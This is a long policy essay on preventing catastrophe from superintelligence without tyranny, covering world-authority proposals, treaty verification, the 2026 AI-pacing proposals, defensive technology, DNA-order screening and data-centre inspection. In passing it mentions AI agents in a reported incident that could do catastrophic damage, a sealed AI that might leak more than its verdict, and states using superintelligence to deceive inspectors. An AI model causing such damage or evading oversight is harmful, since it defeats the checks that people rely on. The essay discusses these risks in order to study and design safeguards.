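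Forethought thinks the possibility of an accidental world government makes several safeguards more attractive. One is for a coalition of democratic governments to run the project, so that if one of them became authoritarian, the others could resist it. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept a worldwide vote. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good thing, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

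Each member would have a fixed number of votes, weighted to reflect differences between countries. If every country had one vote, the citizens of about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power as an American. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. The arrangement would be temporary, like the first agreement for the satellite organisation Intelsat, so that members could design something better with the help of advanced AI. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty.

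The temporary term is hard to guarantee. If one member held 40 of 100 votes and major decisions took 61, that member could block every replacement for the interim system and so keep it going. To prevent this, the project's powers would have to end automatically unless members agreed to renew them, and someone would have to be able to enforce that. The assurances to outsiders have the same weakness as A's promise to B. Outsiders would have more reason to believe them if the project continued to depend on something the outsiders controlled, such as parts of the chip supply.

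Forethought defends leaving most countries out partly by arguing that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people adds far more moral diversity than moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion. This is a good reason to fear a dictator, but it does little to justify denying billions of people a vote on their own future.

### The case against a world authority

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant wanted states to leave their lawless condition by joining a federation that would keep the peace among them while leaving them free. He preferred this to a universal monarchy that absorbed them all. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy.

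AI weakens this argument's prediction that the despotism would collapse, because a superintelligent administration could enforce its laws equally firmly everywhere. The despotism might then never end. Kant's doubts about his proposed federation give supporters of a world authority a better argument. He saw the federation as a substitute for a world republic, which states would refuse to join, and he thought war might always break out again. In his day that meant another European war, which civilisation could survive.

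A world state would also leave nobody outside it. People who flee a tyranny need somewhere to go, and many tyrannies have fallen to foreign armies. Suppose that ten independent countries each have a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. On average one will, but the chance that all ten will is one in 10 billion. Now suppose that a single state with the same 10 per cent risk governs everyone. The average number of people living under tyranny is the same, but there is a one in ten chance that nobody can escape. Bostrom adds that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live.

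This calculation assumes that the ten countries stay independent. There is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them becomes a tyranny, and if superintelligence enabled it to conquer the others, having ten countries would be far more dangerous than having one. A refuge is also useless if a war kills everyone in it. So the value of having many states depends on whether they can still defend themselves against the worst of them.

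In a 2025 interview with *The New York Times*, the investor Peter Thiel warned that fear of nuclear war, AI and other catastrophes could lead people to accept a totalitarian world government that promises peace and safety. He thinks people should fear that government as well as the catastrophes.

Thiel's warning does not show that the dangers are small, because people can exploit a justified fear. The record so far also counts against his prediction. Four decades of fear during the Cold War did not produce a world state, and the alarm about AI in the autumn of 2026 produced mostly voluntary promises. Thiel could reply that one real catastrophe might change this within weeks, as the attacks of September 2001 changed American surveillance. If that is right, people who want limits on a world authority should agree on them before a catastrophe, while they can still bargain calmly.

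### A lead by democracies

Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies, led by the United States, to stay well ahead of China. With a two-year lead, it could spend six months making its AI safe at a critical moment, whereas with only two months it would feel that it had to keep racing. A large lead would also let the alliance impose safety rules on everyone else. He compares this to how the United States offered other countries help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology in return for promises not to build bombs.

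An alliance that could defeat anyone and set the rules for everyone would itself be a world authority, and people in other countries would have no vote in it. Even if it treated them kindly, they would lack non-domination. Aschenbrenner's plan also makes China's position more like B's, because the lead he wants is the change in power that gives a rival a reason to attack first.

He answers that somebody will lead, and that it would be much worse if the Chinese Communist Party did. He expects that a dictator with superintelligence could impose his will on other countries and make his rule at home permanent. This is a serious argument for preventing such a victory, but a weaker one for seeking the power to disarm China, since a balance in which neither side could defeat the other would also prevent it.

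### Whether democratic peace would survive armies without citizens

The case for a democratic alliance rests partly on the thesis that democracies almost never go to war with one another. Goldstein notes that many scholars have defended this thesis, known as the democratic peace, since 1972. Kant had already suggested that republics might be peaceful because citizens will hesitate if war requires their consent. They have to fight the war, pay for it and repair the damage, while a king can start one without giving up his own comforts.

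Robot armies would remove much of that hesitation, and wars with smaller losses are also harder to avoid by bargaining. If machines cut each side's losses from 0.1 to 0.02, only splits between 0.48 and 0.52 would be better than war for both. A disagreement of more than 4 percentage points about each side's chance of winning would then be enough to prevent a deal, compared with more than 20 before.

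The fear of casualties cannot be the whole explanation, because democracies have often fought dictatorships, and their citizens died in those wars too. Some scholars think that democracies expect each other to compromise as they do at home. Others think that open debate makes a democracy's threats and promises easier to believe. Both effects could continue without human armies as long as elected legislatures still debated wars in public and could stop them. Neither would do much to prevent war if AI systems decided in seconds whether to fight, or if one leader commanded what Aschenbrenner calls a perfectly obedient robot army.

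The record may also overstate how much democracy contributes to peace. The political scientists Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa attributed much of the peace between democracies after 1945 to their common interest in opposing the Soviet Union. Democracies competing with each other over superintelligence might not have such a common interest.

### Treaties between rivals

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that any government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to sign will also see that falling a few months behind could leave it behind for good. Each side would therefore be tempted to break out of the treaty and afraid that the other would do so first. He adds that countries have struggled to agree on climate change, even though agreement there should be much easier.

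The comparison with climate change is only partly fair. A climate treaty needs nearly every country to bear costs now for benefits that mostly go to others later. An early treaty on superintelligence might need only the few countries able to build it, and would protect their own governments from destruction. But cheating on such a treaty could bring a far larger reward than cheating on a climate treaty.

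Suppose that keeping the treaty is worth 0.5 to each side, a successful secret breakout is worth 0.9 to the side that cheats, and a breakout that the other side discovers in time is worth 0.3. A side then does better by cheating unless the chance of discovery in time is above two-thirds. Discovery has to come before the secret project gains a decisive lead. If that takes six months, inspectors who find the project in the second month leave the other side four months to respond, but finding it in the seventh month is too late.

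States can therefore enforce a treaty themselves if each can detect cheating and respond before it succeeds. They need a world authority only if breakouts are too fast or too well hidden for that. The speed of a breakout would depend partly on how quickly governments and companies let AI advance.

### What the proposals of 2026 would enforce

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower progress in AI. Amodei worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a more capable version of the agents in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He wanted AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them, democratic governments and companies to agree on limits, and democracies to seek verifiable agreements with authoritarian governments.

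Amodei gave more detail in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law that would add risk assessments, independent testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the government could block unsafe models, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

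A country that waits alone can lose its lead. If its developers are 12 months ahead, adding a 90-day wait to each generation of AI would use up that lead after four generations. This helps explain why Amodei wants to combine the law with tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. From China's side, the combination looks like a slowdown designed to keep America ahead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping called the September plan a "Cold War playbook" and that Donald Trump rejected it because "whoever wins AI wins". The two governments did find some common ground. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

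Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Pachocki also proposed common limits in November and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed him. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published later that month, argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it vastly exceeded human understanding. Developers would therefore agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. The proposal does not name anyone to enforce them. Trump and the leaders of six technology companies had signed a White House accord on superintelligence in September, but Trump called it "morally binding", not legally enforceable, according to Mint.

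The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, includes promises from both governments and companies. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to let independent experts evaluate their models and to build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and to give whistleblowers a safe way to report dangers. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement set no timetable or penalties.

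Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* lists common safety measures, coordinated testing and independent oversight of the most advanced models as parts of the framework. Guterres made the call at a summit in Barbados that did not aim to produce a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

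| Proposal | Main requirement | Who would have to comply | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's law | Outside testing and a wait before AI builds its successor | Frontier developers under American law | The US government, which could block a model |
| OpenAI's limits | Evidence of safeguards before passing each capability threshold | Developers that agree to take part | Not specified |
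| Paris Call | Independent evaluation, incident reports and ways to shut models down | Companies and governments that sign | Nobody yet |
| UN framework | Common safety measures and independent oversight | Member states that adopt it | Left to negotiation |

Of the four plans, only Amodei's would give someone the power to stop a developer, and that power would not extend beyond national borders. None would let anyone stop a government that decided to race ahead, so all four fall far short of both Bostrom's global governance and Thiel's world state. The plans would interfere little with ordinary people, since most of the duties fall on a few companies.

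Critics still see threats to freedom in international rules on AI. *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), a column in The Blaze, warns that an international system could bring in foreign restrictions on what AI may say, and that large companies can afford to comply with rules more easily than new competitors can. Rules limited to matters such as weapons and loss of control would pose little danger to speech, but they could still put new competitors at a disadvantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the AI race is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning. This objection is a reason to give oversight to elected governments and independent inspectors, as Amodei's proposed law partly would.

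Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a much stricter rule, a permanent American ban on superintelligence. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the ban as covering any system able to match or exceed human cognitive performance or to overthrow the government. If every capable country adopted such a ban and kept it, the change in power that makes B attack would not happen. If only the United States did, another country could build superintelligence first, which is Amodei's main objection to stopping.

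Countries could put pressure on AI companies abroad without a world authority by restricting access to their markets. In a message to the Barbados summit, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, and argued that only companies that accept its principles should have access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, similarly wants governments to be able to cut off access to a model in an emergency. A group of countries with enough customers could make such conditions hard for any company to refuse. They would have much less influence over a government building AI for its own army, because that government isn't trying to sell it.

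## Technology that could secure peace with less control

A ban on weapons of mass killing works only if someone can find whoever breaks it. For the worst weapons, that seems to require something like Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. Technology might make that much surveillance unnecessary. Better defences could make attacks fail no matter who attempts them, and better verification methods could detect a forbidden act while revealing almost nothing else.

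### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *d/acc* (2025) that democratic and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When it is hard, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. Hobbes wanted a sovereign to prevent that war, whereas Buterin wants inventors to prevent it by making attacks harder. His programme, defensive acceleration or d/acc, is to develop technology quickly, prioritise technology that protects people, and spread control of it widely.

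Leaving out any of these aims would cause trouble. If people developed all technology quickly without favouring defence, they might create new weapons as fast as new protections. If one company controlled a defence that everyone needed, such as the only vaccine against a common biological weapon, it could refuse to supply its critics.

Defence can reduce risk as much as surveillance can. In the earlier example, a detector that caught 99 per cent of would-be mass killers cut the yearly risk of an attack from 55 to 0.8 per cent but also flagged 8 million innocent people. A defence that made 99 per cent of otherwise successful attacks fail would cut the risk by the same amount without flagging anyone. This assumes that attackers fail independently. If one attacker found a way round the defence and published it, the others could use it.

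Air filtration is a good example, because a filter removes germs from a room without anyone knowing what they are or who released them. Suppose that each person with a new disease infects three others. A single case then leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. But suppose that filters prevent 60 per cent of infections and a vaccine prevents 40 per cent of the rest. Each case then leads to 3 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72 new ones, and the outbreak dies out after about four cases.

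An engineered germ might spread much faster. If each person infected eight others, the same defences would reduce that to 1.92, and the disease would keep spreading. But the tenth round of infection would produce roughly 700 new cases instead of a billion, which would give scientists time to develop a better vaccine. People can also install filters years in advance, whereas a vaccine usually has to match the germ. Filters do little against a disease that spreads through food or touch.

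Some defensive work creates new dangers. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher who had helped investigate the attacks. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses the case to show that defence programmes can produce both the materials and the experts that an attack requires. Filters are safer in this respect because making them doesn't require deadly germs.

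Someone also has to pay for the filters. A shop owner who installs them protects the families and colleagues of every customer, who pay nothing for it, so shops will buy too few. Nielsen points out that Bostrom and Buterin both leave this problem unsolved. He suggests taxing technologies that endanger third parties, perhaps with an "AI danger tax". The rate would be hard to set. American estimates of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide ranged from less than $10 under President Trump to more than $200 under President Biden, and the danger from an AI model is much harder to measure. A building code that required filters would avoid this problem, because legislators would not need to know which invention made the filters necessary.

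### Rules that leave room for invention

The defences people develop depend partly on how freely they can experiment. *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025) draws on a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel favours "dynamism", a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, over "stasis", which values stability and control. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks that AI safety itself is compatible with dynamism but that some of its supporters' proposals are not. Her main example is Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world, which she calls probably her least favourite existential risk paper of all time. She also criticises the common assumption that having only one or a few leading AI projects would be safer.

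Postrel's dynamist rules let people act on their own knowledge and combine simple units in many ways. They also make promises enforceable, protect criticism and competition, and let groups set up competing rules of their own within a common framework. A law that let anyone sell an AI product that had passed a public test, and made the seller pay for any harm, would fit this description better than a board that had to approve every new product.

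Toner thinks several existing AI policy ideas suit a dynamist approach, including transparency, whistleblower protection, independent audits and defensive technology. She values open models because many people can use and test them, though she wants some precautions before anyone releases the most advanced ones. She doesn't consider every free market dynamic. A world where AI systems made all the decisions wouldn't qualify, however inventive its economy, because she also wants to protect human agency.

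She admits that she doesn't have solutions to the hardest problems. When people ask how she would deal with Bostrom's black balls, she replies that if they exist, humanity is probably doomed. That concedes a great deal to Bostrom, who at least offers a way to survive some of them. Her other replies are stronger. She argues that many inventions may be dark grey rather than black, meaning that their danger depends on the society around them, and that measures designed for the worst inventions do harm in a world where none appears. If universal surveillance would save civilisation in one possible world out of ten but make despotism more likely in all ten, its supporters have to account for the added risk of despotism in the other nine.

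### Machine-checked proofs for software

By late 2026, AI had helped defenders most in computer security. Programmers normally look for faults by running a program on many inputs, but they can't try them all. An input of only 32 bytes has about 10^77 possible values. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof that covers every permitted input. It used to be far too slow for most software. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the small core of an operating system.

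In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* describes the method. Claude began with developers' existing test programs for the libraries and turned each one into an exact mathematical statement. It then wrote proofs that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under the stated conditions. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, and a separate program called Rocq checked them. Where Claude found a fault, it could repair the code and prove the repaired version safe.

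No human could read 180 million lines of proof, but nobody has to, because a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the AI has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify. This means people could use some of the work of a superintelligence they neither understood nor trusted.

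The project also found faults that years of testing had missed. One fault in an image decoder appeared only when the input was nearly 64 megabytes and the computer used more than 2 gigabytes of memory. An attacker might supply an input that large, though ordinary tests rarely do.

Proofs apply only to the properties, inputs and assumptions that someone has written down. A program that has been proven not to crash may still let in anyone who types an empty password. RBC-Ukraine adds that the proofs covered only programs that do one thing at a time, on RISC-V chips in a simulated version of the Linux operating system. Most phones and laptops use other kinds of chips. A proof about software also can't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller.

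The hardest part of proving a program correct may become writing down what it should do. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone must specify correct behaviour before an AI can prove anything about it, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will happen in use. In a separate experiment, reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), a Claude model looked for 21 known faults by attempting informal proofs that the code was correct. It found eight when it had to work out what rules the code should follow, and all 21 when researchers told it the rules.

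### The cost of repairing everything at once

Until proofs cover most important software, defenders have to repair faults as they find them, and AI finds them faster than people can repair them. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports on the first month of a project in which about 50 organisations used a Claude model to search important software for faults. Anthropic had disclosed 530 serious faults to the maintainers of open-source programs, who had repaired only 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

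By November 2026, ordinary companies had far more security repairs to install. Microsoft's monthly security release fixed 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). Installing a repair immediately may break a company's systems, but testing it first leaves them exposed for longer. If each repair had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage would be 6 per cent with 63 repairs and 71 per cent with 1,235.

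Waiting to install a security update is dangerous partly because attackers can work backwards from the update to the weakness it fixes. Anyone who has not installed it is then in more danger than before its release. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) cites a Google report that hackers were using AI to find weaknesses this way.

The same article describes a week of failures that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which grounded flights across the country for more than four hours. An internal NSA network for classified information also failed. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on urgent repairs after the discovery of faults in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hurried security work was a less likely cause of the other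 failures. Observer reports that the aviation failure began when a contractor replacing copper lines with fibre installed a router that flooded the network. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) quotes a security specialist who warns that the timing alone doesn't establish a common cause.

The outages are weak evidence that AI-assisted defence is already doing more harm than good, though the NSA's case shows that repairs can disable the systems they protect. The outages also show how much people depend on a few suppliers. A company that can repair a billion computers overnight can also change what those computers do. Users are better protected from that power if they can inspect an update, delay it or switch to another supplier, but each of these freedoms leaves some machines unrepaired for longer.

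### Threats with no affordable defence

Software updates can't stop a nuclear explosion. If people could make nuclear bombs from glass and batteries, as in Bostrom's story, the best defence might be to abandon cities and live in villages of 1,000 people, far enough apart that each bomb could kill at most 1,000. But people would lose most of what they value about cities, including the freedom to live in one.

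Nielsen calls the worst cases "dominant" recipes for ruin, meaning they are extremely difficult to defend against, no matter what other technology people have. His extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He is more worried about tiny machines that copy themselves and spread out of control. He argues that something similar happened in nature when early microbes multiplied and filled the atmosphere with oxygen.

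Software faults are at the other end of the range from nuclear bombs, since a repair costs almost nothing to copy. Disease is in between, because filters and vaccines cost money and take time but can protect people from many different attackers. Nobody knows whether most future weapons will resemble software faults or nuclear bombs. Even if most have an affordable defence, a single weapon with no defence would restore the case for finding attackers before they act.

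### Provably beneficial surveillance

In 2023, Nielsen asked whether people could design a surveillance system that enhances liberty, a goal he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". The system would have to be compatible with liberal values and good enough at stopping catastrophic threats. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees. Some could be mathematical proofs, but others would have to be practical safeguards, because nobody can prove mathematically how a police force will behave.

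Search warrants, courts and the separation of powers already serve part of this goal. Nielsen wants to add cryptography and to give rival institutions a reason to catch each other's abuses. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, which he finds encouraging because designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements. He also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the typical East German, yet seems to do people far less harm. But Apple's customers can buy another phone, and courts can overrule the company. People could not rely on either protection against a peacekeeper with unchecked power.

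Many people tell Nielsen that pervasive surveillance always leads to totalitarianism. He replies that this can't be true of provably beneficial surveillance, since a system that led to totalitarianism would not qualify. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show that anyone could build such a system. Nielsen calls provably beneficial surveillance "an idea of last resort" and writes that it would probably need some deep new ideas.

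Structured transparency is a more general name for arrangements in which each party learns what it needs for an agreed purpose and as little else as possible. A designer has to decide whether the checker can work without seeing the raw data, and how much its answer reveals. Even a yes or no can reveal too much if the question is whether someone plans to vote against the president. Everyone also needs assurance that the data are genuine, that the checker ran the agreed test, and that no single party can change the test.

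### Checking a DNA order

Companies that make DNA to order already check for dangerous sequences. In Nielsen's account from 2024, members of an industry consortium make about 80 per cent of such DNA. They voluntarily compare each order with a database of dangerous germs and keep a record of the order for at least eight years. No rule requires them to encrypt the records or ever delete them, so a thief or a spy could learn a great deal from them about customers' research.

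Nielsen describes proposals for a more private check, and a group called SecureDNA has built a prototype with some of their features. A simplified version works like this.

1. A laboratory sends its order to a DNA maker, which has to see the sequence in order to make it.
2. The maker's computer cuts the sequence into short, overlapping pieces, turns each piece into a number and disguises the number with a secret of its own.
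3. The maker sends the disguised numbers to a key-holder, which scrambles them with a secret key and sends them back.
4. The maker removes its own disguise and leaves the key-holder's scrambling in place.
5. The maker sends the scrambled numbers to a list-holder, whose list of hazards has the same scrambling. The list-holder replies that a piece matches or that none does.
6. If nothing matches, the maker fills the order. If something does, a person checks whether the laboratory has permission to work with the germ.

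A small example shows how the maker can remove its own disguise and leave the key-holder's scrambling. Suppose every result is the remainder after division by 23, and the number 3 represents a piece of DNA. The maker squares 3 and sends 9. The key-holder's secret is to raise numbers to the fourth power, which turns 9 into 6. The maker then raises 6 to the sixth power, which in this arithmetic reverses the squaring and gives 12. Scrambling the original number directly gives the same result, since 3 to the fourth power is 81, which leaves a remainder of 12. So if that piece is on the list of hazards, the scrambled list contains 12. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can find the key by trial and error.

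| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Whether the maker will fill its order | The list of hazards |
| DNA maker | The order, and whether it matched | The rest of the list |
| Key-holder | How many pieces the maker checked | The order and the result |
| List-holder | Which hazard matched, if any | Pieces that did not match |

Keeping the list secret protects the public, because a catalogue of the most dangerous sequences would be useful to an attacker. Different parties hold the key and the list to protect the laboratory, because if they worked together, they could scramble a guess and see whether it appeared in the order. Several organisations could each hold part of the key, so that this abuse would require all of them to take part.

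The check can miss a germ that nobody has thought to list. Nielsen therefore describes a further proposal, to keep an encrypted record of every order that neither the maker nor the screening service can routinely read. If a new germ later started an epidemic, an independent authority could issue a key, much like a search warrant, to reveal whether anyone had ordered its DNA. This would come too late to stop the first attack, but it might identify the attacker and prevent a second. The encryption would also have to withstand years of progress in AI, and the discoveries of 2026 made that less certain.

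An attacker could also order from a company that doesn't check its orders. If the companies that make 80 per cent of synthetic DNA check theirs, an attacker who picks a company at random has a one in five chance of avoiding the checks, but one who knows which companies don't check can always avoid them. The law would have to cover every company that makes DNA and every machine that lets a laboratory make its own. That would restrict laboratories, but most people never order DNA and wouldn't notice.

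Even a complete check may fail to recognise something new. Nielsen imagines a nineteenth-century general who visits the Manhattan Project and sees people separating types of uranium. The secrecy and scale would make the general suspicious, but without modern physics he could not tell what the danger was. The people who write the list might similarly fail to recognise what an attacker was making with the help of a superintelligence. They could have an equally capable AI read each order inside a sealed computer and judge its purpose. The laboratory's privacy would then depend on whether that AI could send out anything except its verdict.

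### Checking a data centre

States that agreed to limit AI could use similar methods on each other. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. It would limit how much computing anyone could use to train a model, and inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were used.

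Suppose each training run is limited to 10^26 calculations. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 calculations a second, can do at most about 8 × 10^25 in 90 days. Inspectors who visit every 90 days and check that no run continues from one period to the next would need to know little more than the number of chips. With 100,000 chips, the centre could do almost eight times the limit, so inspectors would need to know more about what the chips did.

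The owner might still keep most of its secrets. Every hour, the data centre could record a fingerprint of the work on each group of chips. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the model or the data, but doesn't reveal either. The owner would give the fingerprints to the inspectors, who would choose 50 at random. A sealed computer that both sides had examined would then repeat the work behind each one. It would report only whether the fingerprint was genuine and whether the work belonged to a run above the limit.

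A run above the limit would need at least 13 per cent of the centre's capacity over the 90 days. If its share of the records were at least as large, the chance that all 50 checks would miss it would be about 0.1 per cent. The inspectors would learn the size of the centre and the result of the checks, but not how the model worked.

These checks can't detect an undeclared data centre, so the proposed treaty also tracks chips. A limit on calculations also becomes less strict as training becomes more efficient. If researchers learned to train the same model with a tenth of the computing, a country could stay within the limit and still build something the treaty was meant to prevent.

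Some of the necessary technology already exists. Companies sell AI chips that can produce cryptographic evidence of what software they are running. This evidence depends on a "root of trust", a small part of the chip that checks the software before the rest of the chip runs it. Help Net Security reports that a Claude model found a serious flaw in one root of trust, Caliptra, whose update process could let it run unverified software. In a data centre under inspection, a similar flaw might let the owner forge this evidence. It was useful to find the flaw in 2026, before any treaty depended on Caliptra. Machine-checked proofs might one day rule out whole classes of such flaws.

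The complete system is much further from use. No treaty limiting training is in force, so no government has had to prove its compliance to a suspicious rival. A state under inspection could use its own chip designers, spies and perhaps a superintelligence to deceive the inspectors. Both sides would have to trust the sealed computer, although either might have tampered with it. They could build two computers from separate designs and accept a result only when their results matched.

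### Who decides what to look for

The list of hazards has to be secret to be safe, but this makes it hard to challenge what officials put on it. They could add a harmless crop gene to block a laboratory that competes with a state-owned company, and the laboratory would learn only that the maker had refused its order. The student in the first example, whose ministry could add banned subjects in secret, is in the same position. Non-domination therefore requires that the laboratory have a right of appeal to people who can read the list and remove an entry. Additions could also need the agreement of several independent bodies, which could publish the number of entries and refusals every year.

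It is also easy to change what such a system looks for. The method for checking DNA compares numbers, which could as easily stand for photographs or sentences. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to compare photographs that people uploaded from their iPhones with a scrambled list of known images of child abuse. Critics warned that governments would demand that Apple add political images to the list. Apple said it would refuse, but it abandoned the plan in 2022. A check on DNA orders is safer because it sees only DNA orders, so a government that changed the list still couldn't use it to find people organising a protest. The safest checks therefore collect information that has almost no use except to stop a weapon.

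Cryptography can support such limits, for example by ensuring that no single official can open a record. Nielsen compares cryptography to a programmable separation of powers, but he also warns that someone with a gun can force people to hand over their keys. Dividing a key among several people would achieve little if a government could arrest them all at once. Key-holders in several countries would be harder to coerce.

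Proof that people followed a rule does not show that the rule is just. Cryptography could prove that a court had approved every search and that the police had searched only for items on a list, even if the list consisted of a minority's religious texts. A treaty could let two superpowers train far more capable AI than anyone else. Perfect evidence that every country had complied would reassure those superpowers, but billions of people would still live under a limit they had no say in setting.

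## Different ways of life under a limited peacekeeper

People accept common rules more easily when there are few of them. A limited peacekeeper is a common authority that prevents violence between communities and otherwise leaves them to govern themselves. One town could ban AI, another could let AI teach its children, and a third could live by monastic rules. The towns would only have to leave each other alone, and anyone who disliked one town could move to another.

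### Nozick's framework for utopias

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He begins with a fantasy in which you can create any world, and the people in it, by imagining it. Those people can do the same, so anyone who would rather live elsewhere imagines a better world and goes there. A world lasts only if nobody in it wants to leave.

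Nobody could exploit you for long under these conditions. Suppose your presence is worth 10 to each of several communities. If one offers you 6 to join, another gains by offering you 8, and the offers rise towards 10, much as wages rise when firms compete for workers.

Real communities can attack each other, moving costs money, and some groups keep their members ignorant of the alternatives so they will stay. Nozick still thinks a society of many communities would come closer to the fantasy than any single plan could. He doubts that one way of life could suit Buddha, Henry Ford, Emma Goldman and Frank Sinatra. Even if one best society existed, he thinks people would have to find it by trying many and abandoning those they disliked.

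The communities need not be liberal. A commune could refuse to let members opt out of sharing, and a religious town could restrict books, although a state would have no right to do either. A central authority would stop invasions, settle disputes that communities could not settle peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave. He sets aside the question of how to control an authority strong enough to do this, saying he has nothing special to add to the existing literature.

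### Kukathas's archipelago

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas wants even less central authority. In *Plato and Hobbes*, he rejects Plato's picture of society as a ship and Hobbes's picture of it as a single body, because both assume that nobody comes or goes. He prefers an archipelago, with people moving between the islands. Its opposite is the "gulag archipelago", Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's name for the Soviet labour camps, which nobody was free to leave.

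In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Kukathas describes a free society as a collection of competing and overlapping jurisdictions. He wants people to be able to live by their consciences, which requires the freedom to join and leave groups. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) explains that this freedom is valuable even to people with no interest in freedom, because it lets them live by beliefs they may never have chosen. In *Liberalism and Multiculturalism* (1998), Kukathas calls the result a "politics of indifference", in which the state upholds a legal order for peaceful coexistence and takes no interest in whether any particular culture survives.

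*Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?* (Kukathas, 2001) compares two imaginary societies. In the Federation of Liberty, no community may use force against another that has not attacked it. Outsiders can't demand to inspect a community they suspect of abuse, so slavery might survive inside one. In the Union of Liberty, outsiders may step in to protect people's rights. But a court then has to decide what liberty requires, and the most powerful groups will probably capture it. Kukathas thinks no third option exists and reluctantly prefers the Federation.

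The Federation's ban on inspections is a problem for peace as well as for freedom. Neighbours may be able to wait until a community threatens them if the threat is an army, because they can see it gathering, but they can't see a few people making a disease indoors. Once such weapons exist, the communities need some right to inspect each other, which moves them a step towards the Union.

### Technology that strengthens boundaries

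Both proposals depend on boundaries that outsiders cannot easily cross. Developers could deliberately strengthen those boundaries as AI makes people more powerful. In ordinary life, respecting people's boundaries and improving their welfare usually call for the same policies, such as ending wars of aggression. The two goals could call for different policies once someone can use a superintelligence to rearrange the whole world for what they consider everyone's good. Stopping anyone from imposing their values on everyone would then be at least as important as choosing good values for the AI.

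Encryption, protection from airborne disease, home solar power and privately run AI could all help a community resist outside pressure. There is some historical evidence that technology affects freedom in this way. A small elite could monopolise scarce bronze weapons, but cheap iron and, much later, mass-produced firearms made rulers depend on large numbers of ordinary people.

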